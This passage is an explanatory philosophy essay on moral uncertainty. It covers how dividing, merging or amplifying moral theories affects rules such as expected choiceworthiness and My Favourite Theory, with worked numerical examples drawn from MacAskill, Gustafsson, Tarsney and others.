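# Theory individuation and amplified theories in expected choiceworthiness

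## Expected choiceworthiness and three ways to redraw a list of theories

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about the facts to which they apply. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know these facts and still not know whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

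One much-discussed answer is that Alice should give each moral theory a probability, ask how much is at stake if it is true, and pick the option that does best on average. This requires a list of theories, which she could write in more than one way. Utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much total wellbeing as possible, could be a single entry or a dozen variants. Philosophers use the term *theory individuation* for deciding what counts as one theory and what counts as two. If that decision can change what Alice ought to do, then either the method is faulty or theory individuation is more than the bookkeeping it appears to be.

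### The rule

The method is modeled on expected utility theory, the orthodox account of choice when the facts are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains the theory with a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has one drug that will relieve a patient's skin complaint without curing it. She also has two others, one that would cure the complaint and one that would kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If a cure has a utility of 100, relief 90 and death −100, each risky drug has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while the safe drug has 90. The doctor should therefore prescribe the safe drug, even though she is certain that one of the others would do better.

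To carry this over to ethics, put moral theories where the possible facts were. The agent has a credence in each theory, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and her credences sum to 1. Each theory also assigns every option a number, its choiceworthiness, which expresses how strongly the theory favours that option. With p₁ for the credence in theory 1 and CW₁(a) for the choiceworthiness of option a on that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of a is

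EC(a) = p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + … + pₙ × CWₙ(a)

and the agent should choose an option for which this sum is highest.

Expected choiceworthiness depends on stakes as well as probability. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She has credence 0.6 in a view on which she owes special help to her relatives, which assigns a choiceworthiness of 60 to giving to family and 40 to giving to a malaria charity. She has credence 0.4 in an impartial view, which assigns 10 to family and 1,000 to the charity. Giving to the charity has an expected choiceworthiness of 424, compared with 40 for giving to family, even though the more probable view favors family.

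The main argument for the rule is that moral uncertainty does not seem different enough from other kinds to need a different treatment. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is unsure whether chickens are persons and cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or what personhood requires. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat chicken. Others reject any such rule. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls externalism, what an agent ought to do depends on the moral truth and her evidence about the facts, not on her moral doubts. If externalism is right, redrawing the list of theories does not change what she ought to do.

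For everyone else, it matters a good deal what may go on the list, and the literature is permissive about this. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) usually speak of complete theories, but they allow an entry to be a partial theory or even a single consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) draws a harsher conclusion from a similar starting point, arguing that the sum is undefined on very weak assumptions about what a moral theory is. A finite list of theories with numbers attached is therefore already an idealisation.

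### A running case

Suppose an agent can kill one person to save several others (option A) or refrain (option B). She has 80% credence in a rights view, on which killing an innocent person is gravely wrong even when it benefits others, and 20% credence in a utilitarian view. The rights view favours B over A by 10, and the utilitarian view favours A over B by 30.

| Option | Rights view (80%) | Utilitarian view (20%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
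|---|---|---|---|
| A: kill one to save several | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| B: refrain | 10 | 0 | 8 |

B wins by 8 to 6. The stakes are three times as large on the utilitarian view, but the agent finds it only a quarter as likely as the other view. The margin is deliberately thin, and the two options would tie at 7.5 if the agent's credence in the utilitarian view were 25%.

### Where the numbers come from

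The 10 and the 30 need some defence, because moral theories do not themselves assign numbers to options. On the usual account, a theory ranks options, including gambles between them. If the ranking satisfies John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's consistency conditions, we can construct numbers that represent it.

Suppose a third option, C, falls between A and B on the utilitarian view, which ranks getting C for certain level with a gamble that yields A one time in three and B otherwise. C is then a third of the way up from B to A, so if B is at 0 and A is at 30, C is at 10. But B at 0, A at 60 and C at 20 represents the same ranking equally well, and so does B at 5, A at 35 and C at 15. In each version the gap between A and B is three times the gap between C and B, and the ranking contains no further information. In general, if the numbers CW(a) represent a theory, so do k × CW(a) + c,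 for any positive multiplier k and any constant c. In technical terms, the numbers are unique up to a positive affine transformation. Fahrenheit and Celsius are related in the same way, since they describe the same temperatures with a different unit and zero.

*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* distinguishes what is real in the numbers a theory assigns to options from what is an artefact of notation. The order of the options and the ratios between differences are real, while the unit and the zero point are artefacts. This causes no trouble within a single theory, since changing the unit or the zero point doesn't change the choices the theory yields.

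Adding numbers from different theories creates a problem that comes only from the multiplier. In the running case, adding 100 to every utilitarian number raises both options by 0.2 × 100 = 20, so B still leads by 2. But doubling the utilitarian numbers makes A win by 12 to 8, and halving them makes B win by 8 to 3, even though the utilitarian ranking stays the same. Makins calls this the Scale Problem and concludes that a rule whose verdict depends on an arbitrary choice of unit offers no recommendation. *The Hard Problem* compares adding such numbers to trying to average 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius.

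Rescaling one theory's numbers can greatly change what an agent should do under the rule of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden considers an agent who is sure that only happiness matters but unsure whether to rank worlds by total or average happiness. She could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness. If she scores worlds by total happiness on one view and average happiness on the other, she should go ahead unless she is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Multiplying the average view's numbers by 12 billion leaves its ranking unchanged but lowers this threshold to 50%. Hedden sees nothing in either view that could make one of these scales the right one, and takes this as a reason to abandon the rule.

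Its defenders look for a shared unit for comparing differences in choiceworthiness across theories. Some find the unit in values that the theories share, some posit a single scale of choiceworthiness for all theories, and some normalise the theories by rescaling each one according to a fixed rule. The philosopher Jacob Ross tried to say what such a comparison would mean in practice. In the running case, he would take "three times the stakes" to mean that an agent divided between the two views should switch to A once her credence in the utilitarian view passes 25%. Hedden objects that this is circular, since the rule was supposed to produce such verdicts and now depends on them. The objection has force against anyone who hopes to derive every verdict from credences and rankings alone, but less against someone who already has firm judgements about a few cases and wants to extend them consistently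 to others.

### Splitting, merging, amplifying

Suppose the agent has a common scale, so that the 10 and the 30 can be taken at face value. She can redraw her list by splitting a theory, merging several, or adding a version of a theory with larger stakes.

The simplest split produces an *exact duplicate*, a second entry for a theory that has the same choiceworthiness numbers and shares the original entry's credence. If the agent writes the utilitarian view down twice, at 10% each, the case for A comes to 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 30 = 6, as before. The same holds for any theory and any division of its credence, because the parts add up to the original credence. This counts as duplication only if the two entries share that credence, without taking any from another theory such as the rights view.

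More often a split yields *refinements*, versions of a view that agree on most options and differ on some. Two utilitarians may agree wherever only people are affected but disagree about animals. MacAskill and colleagues describe an agent who discovers that the utilitarianism she had in mind covered two slightly different forms. If both forms favour A over B by 30, the split is a duplication for this choice. If one favours A by 20 and the other by 40, at 10% credence each, the sum is 2 + 4 = 6, which is also unchanged. But if the figures are 30 and 55, the sum is 3 + 5.5 = 8.5, and A overtakes B. A refinement leaves an option's expected value unchanged exactly when the credence-weighted average of the new numbers equals the old number.

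*Merging* runs the other way. The agent replaces several theories by one, whose numbers are their credence-weighted average and whose credence is their sum. The versions at 20 and 40 become a single theory at 30 with 20% credence, and 0.2 × 30 = 6. This works for any theories on a common scale, since

p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) = (p₁ + p₂) × [p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a)] / (p₁ + p₂)

and the right-hand side is the merged credence times the merged number. The agent could even merge the rights view with the utilitarian view. She would then have one theory, with credence 1, that gives A 6 and B 8. Probably nobody has ever believed such a theory, but the sum is indifferent to that. Without a common scale the merged theory would not exist, because its numbers would depend on the units that she happened to average.

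An *amplified theory* has the same structure as another theory, meaning the same ranking and the same ratios between differences, but every difference is k times as large, where k is greater than 1. Suppose k is 2, so the amplified utilitarian view favours A over B by 60, and suppose it takes half of the utilitarian credence. The case for A becomes 0.1 × 30 + 0.1 × 60 = 9, which is greater than 8, so the agent should now kill the one to save the several.

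Amplification is odd in that a person certain of utilitarianism would make the same choice in every situation, gambles included, as a person certain of its amplified version. The two versions can lead to different choices only when a person also has some credence in a rival theory. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, which uses the credences of the running case, an agent with 20% credence in an amplified utilitarianism and 80% in a non-consequentialist view will side with utilitarianism more often than one whose 20% is in the ordinary version.

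### Redescription and change of belief

So duplication and merging don't change the sum, amplification does, and refinement may or may not. Whether a change in the sum is a defect depends on what the agent was doing when she redrew the list.

She may have only written down the same beliefs differently. If the rule's verdict then changes, the rule is at fault, since whether to kill someone cannot depend on how an agent lists her opinions. But she may have changed her mind, and now have credence in something in which she had none, or more credence in it than before. A changed verdict is then desirable, because a rule that gave the same answer whatever she came to believe would be useless to her.

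To tell the two apart, we can ignore the theories' names and ask how likely the agent thinks each possible gap between A and B is. At the start she has 80% credence that B is better by 10 and 20% that A is better by 30. Exact duplication changes neither credence, so it is a redescription, and expected choiceworthiness passes the test.

Refinement is harder to classify, because how to classify it depends on what the old number stood for. If the agent wrote 30 as a rough figure covering versions she would have put at 20 and 40, spelling them out redescribes the theory in finer detail. If she wrote 30 because she had only one version in mind, and then came across another that she puts at 55, she has learned something about ethics, and the switch to A is not a fault in the rule.

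After merging, the agent can no longer see that her utilitarian credence was spread over 20 and 40. Expected choiceworthiness stays the same because it uses only averages. This depends on the rule's neutrality about risk, which MacAskill and colleagues assume for simplicity, though they are open to a version that weights risk. A rule that gave extra weight to the worse possibilities could value A differently before and after the merger, but exact duplication would still make no difference.

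For amplification, the test itself is disputed. At face value, the agent has changed her beliefs by moving 10% of her credence from a gap of 30 to a gap of 60, so she should expect the verdict to change too. But this reading assumes that 30 and 60 describe different moral possibilities. If a theory is only its ranking, they are one theory in two units, as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are one temperature. The new entry is then a duplicate, and the verdict should have stayed at 8 to 6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether two theories that agree on the ranking of all possible actions and outcomes can be rivals at all, and about what evidence could favour one over the other. MacAskill and colleagues answer that they can be rivals, because a theory also includes an account of why acts are right or wrong, and two such accounts can differ over how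 much is at stake.

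## Following the most probable theory, and how to count theories

An agent who never compares stakes across theories does not need to settle whether 30 and 60 describe different moral possibilities. She can follow the theory in which she has most credence, a rule philosophers call My Favourite Theory. In the running case, she would refrain from killing because the rights view has 80% of her credence. The rule ignores the size of the stakes, so it makes no difference whether the utilitarian view favours killing by 30, 60 or 30 million.

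Edward Gracely gave an early argument for the rule in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories* (1996). Suppose the ethical system that an agent finds most plausible mildly supports an action, while a less plausible system strongly condemns it. To hold back out of caution, she must compare the strength of the condemnation with that of the support. Gracely argued that ethical systems differ too much in their accounts of morality for this comparison to be valid, so the agent should act on the most defensible one. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) adds that many people already live this way, deciding that they are Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and then trying to follow the theory they have chosen.

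The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that ignoring stakes is reckless. Suppose an agent has slightly more than half of her credence in theory T1 and the rest in theory T2. Going "up" is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, while going "down" is worth 4 on both. Going up instead of down gains 1 if T1 is true and loses 3 if T2 is true, so going down looks like the sensible hedge, yet My Favourite Theory recommends going up. But the objection assumes that a unit of value on T1 equals a unit on T2, so someone who thinks units can't be compared across the two theories can dismiss it.

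### One theory or two?

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman gave the rule its most thorough defence in 2014 and repaired two smaller faults. The first arises when two theories are tied as most probable. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. The simple rule would let him sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday, following the pro-life view, and punish himself for it on Thursday, following the pro-choice view. In the repaired version, John may not act on a tied theory if it is the one he has violated most recently, so he can't switch sides on Thursday. The second fault arises when the favourite theory permits two options and the second favourite forbids one of them. The simple rule allows either option, although only one carries a moral risk. The repaired version applies the less probable theories in order until one of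 them favours an option.

Neither repair helps with the problem of counting theories. MacAskill and colleagues describe Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 40% credence in a non-consequentialist view that forbids the killing and 60% in a form of utilitarianism that permits it, so under My Favourite Theory she should kill. She then notices that her utilitarianism covers two slightly different views, both of which permit the killing, and she gives each 30%. Non-consequentialism, still at 40%, is now her favourite theory, so she must not kill.

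Sophie is still 60% confident that killing is permissible. She has only described her opinion in more detail, yet the verdict has flipped. This can happen even when one view has a large majority. In the running case, dividing the rights view into five versions at 16% each would put the utilitarian view in the lead with 20%, although the agent would still be 80% sure that killing is wrong.

To block such manoeuvres, Gustafsson and Torpman needed a criterion for when two theories count as one. They treat two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if the agent is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe differently. An exact duplicate is therefore a version of the original theory, so their credences are added together. An amplified version also counts as the same theory, because it ranks every option and gamble as the original does.

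My Favourite Theory needs the criterion never to count an amplified version of a theory as a separate theory. If half of Sophie's 60% credence in utilitarianism went to an amplified version, and that version counted separately, her credences would again be 40/30/30 and the verdict would flip, even though My Favourite Theory ignores stakes. The criterion counts both versions as one theory with 60% credence.

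It helps less with Sophie's original problem. If she might one day face a choice on which her two forms of utilitarianism disagree, they count as two theories, and non-consequentialism is the most probable. The count is now definite, but it depends on what she expects to encounter. Two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over animals would be one theory if she were certain that she would never make a decision affecting animals, but two if she had any doubt about that.

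MacAskill and colleagues think the criterion makes things worse, because real agents have many such doubts. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit, unequally distributed (option A), and a slightly smaller total, equally distributed (option B). She has 2% credence in utilitarianism, which recommends A. The other 98% is in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know how much more they matter, so her credence is spread over 98 versions at 1% each. All 98 recommend B, and they disagree with one another only in a few rare cases. Since Tracy might face one of those cases, the criterion treats them as 98 theories. Utilitarianism is then her most probable theory, so she has to choose A, although she is 98% sure that A is wrong.

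### Counting credence by option

An obvious remedy is to compare options by the total credence in the theories that permit them, instead of comparing the credence in each theory. Under this rule, called My Favourite Option, an agent chooses whatever is most likely to be permissible. For Tracy, B is 98% likely to be permissible. For Sophie, killing is 60% likely to be permissible both before and after she divides utilitarianism. Amplification makes no difference either, since an amplified theory permits exactly what the original does.

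The rule still takes no account of stakes. MacAskill and colleagues describe Susan, who is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees has any moral value. Option A is permissible if their welfare has no value and extremely wrong if it has a lot. Option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. They think B is the appropriate hedge, but neither My Favourite Option nor My Favourite Theory can select it, because no theory that Susan takes seriously permits it. A sceptic about exchange rates can again object that "slightly" on one theory and "extremely" on another do not share a scale. The objection is weaker here than against the choice between up and down, since only a very lopsided exchange rate would make A or C better than B.

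Counting permissions also assumes that permissibility means the same thing on every theory. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, points out that one might expect permission from a demanding theory, which allows few options, to count for more than permission from a lenient one. Treating them alike is already a rough comparison between theories, though a much weaker one than putting their stakes on a common scale.

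The counting problem can return with My Favourite Option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this approach is sensitive to how we individuate options. Suppose an agent's credences have the same numbers as Sophie's, but are divided among acts instead of theories: 40% that she may keep her money and must not give it away, 30% that she must give it to a malaria charity, and 30% that she must give it to a famine charity. If her options are "keep" and "give", giving wins with 60%. If they are "keep", "malaria" and "famine", keeping wins with 40%.

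The rule can also make an agent's choices cyclical. Suppose she divides her credence equally among three theories. One ranks three options in the order X, Y, Z, another in the order Y, Z, X, and the last in the order Z, X, Y. In a choice between X and Y, she is two-thirds confident that X is right. She is just as confident that Y is right over Z, and Z over X. If she starts with Z, she will pay a little to swap it for Y, a little more to swap Y for X, and a little more again to swap X for Z. She ends up with Z again after making three payments, a pattern philosophers call a value pump.

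Gustafsson uses these cycles to defend his verdict on Tracy. He argues that anyone who finds it obvious that she should choose B must have one of two reasons. They may think that she should do what is most likely to be right, but that is My Favourite Option, which is vulnerable to value pumps. Or they may think that the 98 prioritarian theories belong together, but then there is a preferred way of individuating theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. He also considers the more modest view that a theory with tiny credence should not determine what an agent does. He replies that this view is a weaker form of My Favourite Option and still leads to the same cycles, though less often, much as requiring a supermajority makes voting paradoxes rarer without removing them.

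Choosing a preferred grouping is not so easy, however, because the 98 theories agree about Tracy's present choice but disagree about others, so a grouping that suits this decision may not suit the next one. Grouping theories for each decision according to what they recommend would amount to My Favourite Option. The defence of My Favourite Theory therefore depends heavily on how bad the cycles are. MacAskill and colleagues accept that their own account can yield cyclic preferences across different choices. They say that whether this commits an agent to a bad sequence of choices depends on whether she should look ahead and pick the sequence with the best outcome.

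Gustafsson also replies that a bias against prioritarianism may be deserved. The exact weight prioritarianism gives to the worse off is arbitrary, and arbitrariness is a drawback in a moral theory. But Tracy has presumably already allowed for that in arriving at 98%. If the rule then penalises prioritarianism for having many versions, the same drawback is counted twice.

### Grouping theories that can be compared

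Tarsney has a less drastic way of keeping related theories together. He describes an agent with 99% credence in some form of commonsense morality and 1% in classical utilitarianism. Commonsense morality leaves many questions open, such as how wrong it is to break a promise, or whether duties to one's children are twice or five times as strong as duties to strangers. Her 99% credence is therefore divided among many fully specified versions, each of which gets less than 1%. Classical utilitarianism is already fully specified, so on Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion she would always have to follow it.

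In Tarsney's coarse-grained form of My Favourite Theory, the agent first sorts her theories into comparability classes. Theories in a class share enough content for her to compare their stakes with one another, but she cannot compare them with the stakes of any theory outside the class. She then combines the theories within each class and follows the class in which she has the most credence. If the versions of commonsense morality are comparable with one another but not with utilitarianism, they form a class with up to 99% of her credence. Gustafsson has suggested a similar rule, in which the agent maximises expected choiceworthiness within her favourite class.

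MacAskill and colleagues reply that Tracy's case recurs if none of her 99 theories is comparable with any other. Each class then has a single member, and utilitarianism wins with 2% credence. This assumption is strained, since prioritarian theories that differ only slightly in their weights have about as much in common as any two theories could. Even without it, an amplified theory can again change the verdict if the shared scale allows for such theories, because the agent averages numbers on that scale within a class. The agent also still follows the class with the most credence, so a class with 40% loses to one with 60% but beats two classes with 30% each that cannot be compared with each other.

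This will happen to any rule of the same form. Such a rule partitions the agent's credence into cells and acts on the most probable cell. When a cell with credence p is split into two cells with credences q and p − q, both are smaller than p, and a rival cell may become the most probable. A criterion of individuation can at most identify one partition as the correct one. An average does not need such a criterion, because exact duplicates together contribute what the undivided theory did. For the same reason, splitting theories does not affect My Favourite Option. The probability that an option is permissible is itself an average of a score that is 1 on every theory that permits the option and 0 on every other theory.

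Rules that give every theory some influence can also be sensitive to how theories are divided, and under them division can strengthen a view, whereas under My Favourite Theory it weakens one. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes a voting scheme in which each theory has a budget that depends on its credence, and casting n votes uses n² units of the budget. A theory's votes are therefore proportional to the square root of its credence. In a trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology give 55% of the vote to diverting it. If deontology is split into two theories at 20% each, their combined share rises to about 54%, and the agent does not divert the trolley.

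Averaging choiceworthiness across theories is safe only if such an average exists, and *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* denies that it does. The theories must also share a common scale, and My Favourite Theory was attractive because it didn't need one.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson has since turned against My Favourite Theory, for a reason unrelated to how theories are counted. He considers an agent who has credence 1/2 in each of T1 and T2. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Reading it will raise her credence in the theory it supports to 1/2 + ε, where 0 < ε < 1/4. She will then face one of two choices, depending on what the paper says.

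| The paper supports | Option | Value on T1 | Value on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Up | 5 | 1 |
| T1 | Down | 4 | 4 |
| T2 | Up | 1 | 5 |
| T2 | Down | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory tells her to go up in either case. If the paper supports T1, then T1 is her favourite and prefers 5 to 4, and if it supports T2, the same goes for T2. We can now ask how good this plan looks before she has read the paper, on the assumption that T1 is true. The paper is evidence about which theory is true, so it is more likely to support T1 if T1 is true. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that it does is

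(1/2 + ε) × 1/2 ÷ 1/2 = 1/2 + ε

and the expected value of always going up, if T1 is true, is

(1/2 + ε) × 5 + (1/2 − ε) × 1 = 3 + 4ε

Always going down is worth 4, which is more than 3 + 4ε because ε is less than 1/4. For instance, if reading the paper moves her credence from 50% to 60%, her plan is worth 3.4. The numbers are symmetrical, so the same holds if T2 is true. The agent is therefore certain in advance that, whichever theory is correct, her plan has a lower expected value than another plan open to her.

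A defender of My Favourite Theory cannot answer Gustafsson's objection by rejecting exchange rates between theories, because he never uses one. He compares 3 + 4ε with 4 on T1 and again on T2, but never compares a value on T1 with a value on T2.

She could avoid the bad plan by choosing a better one at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore the moral evidence in the paper, and that nothing makes her earlier standpoint more authoritative than her later one. Because it may also seem contrived that her stakes depend on what the paper says, he gives a version in which a random event, independent of the paper, decides which choice she faces. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories. Going up is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and chance determines which theory gets the 7. She goes up only when that is better on her favourite theory. This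 plan has an expected value of 5 + 3ε on each theory, compared with 6 for always going down, so it is worse on both whenever ε is less than 1/3.

The argument also applies to several rules other than My Favourite Theory. Each choice in the table has two options, and the theories disagree about which is better. Without a comparison of stakes, only the slightly higher credence in one theory can break the tie. My Favourite Option therefore also selects up both times. So does the Borda rule, which scores an option on each theory by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and then weights the scores by credence. Up scores 1 on the more probable theory and −1 on the other, for a weighted total of 2ε, while down totals −2ε. Range normalisation, which makes the gap between the best and worst options the same on every theory, scores up at 1/2 + ε and down at 1/2 − ε. With only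 two options, variance normalisation equalises the same gap and so gives the same verdict.

These last three rules could avoid the bad plan if they were applied to more than the options currently available. If the Borda rule and range normalisation are applied to all the plans available at the start, both recommend going down. But what the agent should do would then depend on options she can no longer take, which Gustafsson finds implausible. If the rules are applied to all possible options, the Borda score becomes infinity minus infinity for most of them, and range normalisation does not work for theories such as total utilitarianism, on which there is no best possible option. MacAskill and colleagues apply variance normalisation to all possible options, using a measure that gives some options more weight than others, but Gustafsson thinks the measure is unmotivated.

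An agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness avoids the bad plan whatever exchange rate she uses, as long as she keeps to the same one. Suppose again that the paper moves her credence to 60%. After news that supports T1, she should go up only if a unit on T1 is worth more than 2 units on T2. After news that supports T2, she should go up only if a unit on T1 is worth less than half a unit on T2. No exchange rate meets both conditions, so she will never go up both times. For this reason, Gustafsson now suggests that maximising expected value may be the best available approach, even if its recommendations are partly arbitrary.

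He does not think a common scale would remove the arbitrariness. Even if all theories shared one, there could be both a utilitarianism and an amplified utilitarianism on that scale, and the agent would have to divide her credence between them. The standard arguments for utilitarianism do not favour either, since they do not concern the size of the stakes. Gustafsson and Torpman's criterion avoids this problem by counting the two as a single theory, but an agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness must decide how to divide her credence, because her verdicts may depend on it.

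## The case that an amplified theory is a distinct theory

An agent has to divide her credence between utilitarianism and an amplified utilitarianism only if they are two distinct theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that they can be, and use this point against what they call structural accounts, which compare theories only by features such as the gap between the best and worst options or the spread of the numbers the theories assign to options. Their argument has two premises. The first is that it can be reasonable to have some credence in each of two theories when one amplifies the other. The second is that if this is reasonable, every structural account is false.

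The second premise is almost true by definition. The two theories have the same structure, so any rule that uses only structure must treat them alike. Range normalisation, for example, would scale down the amplified theory until its best and worst options were as far apart as the original's. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about reasonable belief, which is fairly modest. It requires showing only that someone who treats the amplified theory as a separate possibility is not making a mistake, not that the theory is true.

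### Three changes of mind

The main example concerns Sophie, who this time starts out as a partialist utilitarian. She thinks that everyone's welfare has value, and that her relationships with family and friends give their welfare extra value. She then comes to think that everyone's welfare counts equally, for one of two reasons. She might decide that relationships add no value after all, so her family matters only as much as strangers always did. Or she might decide that she should "be a brother to all", and that her relationship with any human being adds the value she used to reserve for family and friends. MacAskill and colleagues call the first view Benthamite utilitarianism and the second kinship utilitarianism.

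Suppose Sophie used to think a benefit was worth 1 if it went to a stranger and 3 if it went to a relative.

| View | Benefit to a stranger | Benefit to a relative |
|---|---|---|
| Partialist utilitarianism | 1 | 3 |
| Benthamite utilitarianism | 1 | 1 |
| Kinship utilitarianism | 3 | 3 |

The two impartial views rank all options and gambles identically, and kinship utilitarianism amplifies the Benthamite view with k = 3.

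Thomas used to think that human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare, because humans are rational as well as sentient. He now values them equally. He may have stopped believing that rationality adds value, in which case he values human welfare less than before, or he may have started to believe that animals are rational in the relevant sense, in which case he values animal welfare more. Ursula used to think that wrong acts were ten times as wrong as wrong omissions, and now thinks they are equally wrong. If she now thinks omissions are worse than she used to, it may be fitting for her to feel horror at having let people die, whereas if she now thinks acts are less wrong, it may be fitting for her to blame killers less.

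### Five differences between Sophie's views

MacAskill and colleagues list five respects in which the Benthamite and kinship views differ. Not all of them show a difference in stakes.

One difference is in what makes acts right or wrong. For a Benthamite, saving a life is good only because it increases total welfare. On the kinship view, it is also good because of Sophie's relationship with the person she saves. MacAskill and colleagues infer that killing is worse on the kinship view, because the killer both reduces welfare and violates a special obligation, and committing both wrongs is worse than committing only one of them.

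That principle is plausible within a single theory, but applying it across two theories requires assuming that reducing welfare is equally bad on both. Suppose someone holds that the welfare in a benefit contributes 1/3 of a unit and the relationship 2/3. She recognises two reasons where the Benthamite recognises one, yet the total is 1 on both views, so the stakes can be the same even when there are more grounds. The difference in grounds still suggests that Sophie is considering two theories rather than one theory in two notations.

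The partialism that Sophie started with supports the further assumption. It agrees with the Benthamite view about strangers and with the kinship view about family. If we hold the shared parts fixed, the numbers in the table follow, including the factor of 3. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney defends comparisons of this kind with the case of Clara, who is certain that pleasure has value but unsure whether beauty does too. She can therefore use a unit of pleasure to put both views on one scale.

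Tarsney adds that two theories can agree about what has value without agreeing about how much value it has. Clara might accept the pleasure-only view assuming that value is a robust, mind-independent feature of the world, and the wider view assuming that morality is only the pursuit of whatever we happen to value. She would then have no obvious reason to think that pleasure is worth the same on both views.

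Shared parts can also conflict. MacAskill and colleagues imagine an agent who divides her credence equally among three theories. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good kept its value from theory to theory, a unit of pleasure would be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney's account avoids this contradiction by requiring the agent to have some belief that explains why a good is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because a sceptic denies that any such belief is needed.

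The same complaint applies to their own example. Sophie's two views differ by a factor of 3 only if she already believes that strangers on one view, and family on the other, matter as much as they did before. This need not defeat the argument against structural accounts, which requires only that her belief be permissible. But her belief does not explain what would make the comparison true.

The two theories are also supposed to differ in which attitudes they make fitting. If Sophie becomes a Benthamite, it seems fitting for her to be disappointed, because her family matters less than she thought. If she accepts the kinship view, wonder and a sense of new connection with strangers seem more fitting. But these are reactions to a change of view, so they would not be fitting for someone who had always held either theory. The attitudes therefore add little to the comparison with partialism, unless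 it is also fitting for a lifelong believer in kinship to care three times as much about everyone as a lifelong Benthamite does. MacAskill and colleagues do not base their scale on attitudes. They consider measuring choiceworthiness by how much blame an act deserves, but object that this does not explain where numerical degrees of blameworthiness come from.

Sophie's evidence can also favour one view over the other. She may find it abhorrent to downgrade her family, or metaphysically spooky that relationships add value to welfare. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that she is considering a single theory. But her evidence concerns whether relationships add value, and does not bear on the size of the stakes apart from that.

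The remaining difference is that the kinship view, like any amplified theory, will outweigh a rival more often under moral uncertainty. Using this as evidence that amplified theories exist is circular, because the verdicts differ only if the kinship view enters the expected choiceworthiness sum with larger numbers. Someone who rescales both views to the same range will get the same verdict from each.

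MacAskill and colleagues themselves reject Ross's way of deriving comparisons between theories from verdicts about what to do under uncertainty. They give the case of Kate, who has 80% credence in common-sense views about how to spend her money and 20% in Peter Singer's view that she has strong obligations to relieve extreme poverty. Donating seems appropriate, but only because more already seems to be at stake on Singer's view. Since the comparison explains the verdict, the verdict cannot make the comparison true.

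### Pure amplification

Sophie's numbers are larger because the kinship view contains a reason that the Benthamite view lacks. Amplification is pure when there is no such reason. The two theories then have the same grounds and the same arguments in their favour, and only the size of every difference in choiceworthiness changes. The amplified utilitarian view in the running case was a pure amplification, since it came with no reason why twice as much should be at stake.

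A pure amplification has the same grounds and evidence as the original theory. It can still differ in how strongly one should feel about everything, how it compares with a third theory, and what an agent should do under uncertainty. But these differences all presuppose a common scale, so we cannot use them to show that a common scale exists.

Ursula's case comes closest to pure amplification. MacAskill and colleagues say that her two possible views differ in their grounds, as Sophie's do, but they do not name the grounds. Perhaps she used to think that actively doing harm added to its wrongness, and now either rejects that factor or thinks it applies to omissions too, in which case she is like Sophie. If she has no such explanation, the only change is that a ratio of 10 to 1 has become 1 to 1, and it is unclear what would make it true that omissions became more wrong rather than that acts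 became less wrong.

The argument against structural accounts needs only one genuine pair of theories, and Sophie's is a good candidate. But MacAskill and colleagues also claim that for any theory and any multiplier k, there is a distinct theory whose numbers are k times as large. On this view, "utilitarianism" names an infinite class of theories, one for each level of amplification. Cases like Sophie's cannot establish this, because in each of them the grounds change along with the stakes, so a utilitarianism that differs from the ordinary kind only in making everything 7% more important needs some other defence.

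### A scale that exists apart from the theories

That defence comes from metaphysics. As *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* explains, MacAskill modelled choiceworthiness on electric charge in *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), the doctoral thesis that this part of the book draws on. The unit in which we measure charge is arbitrary, but an object's charge is not.

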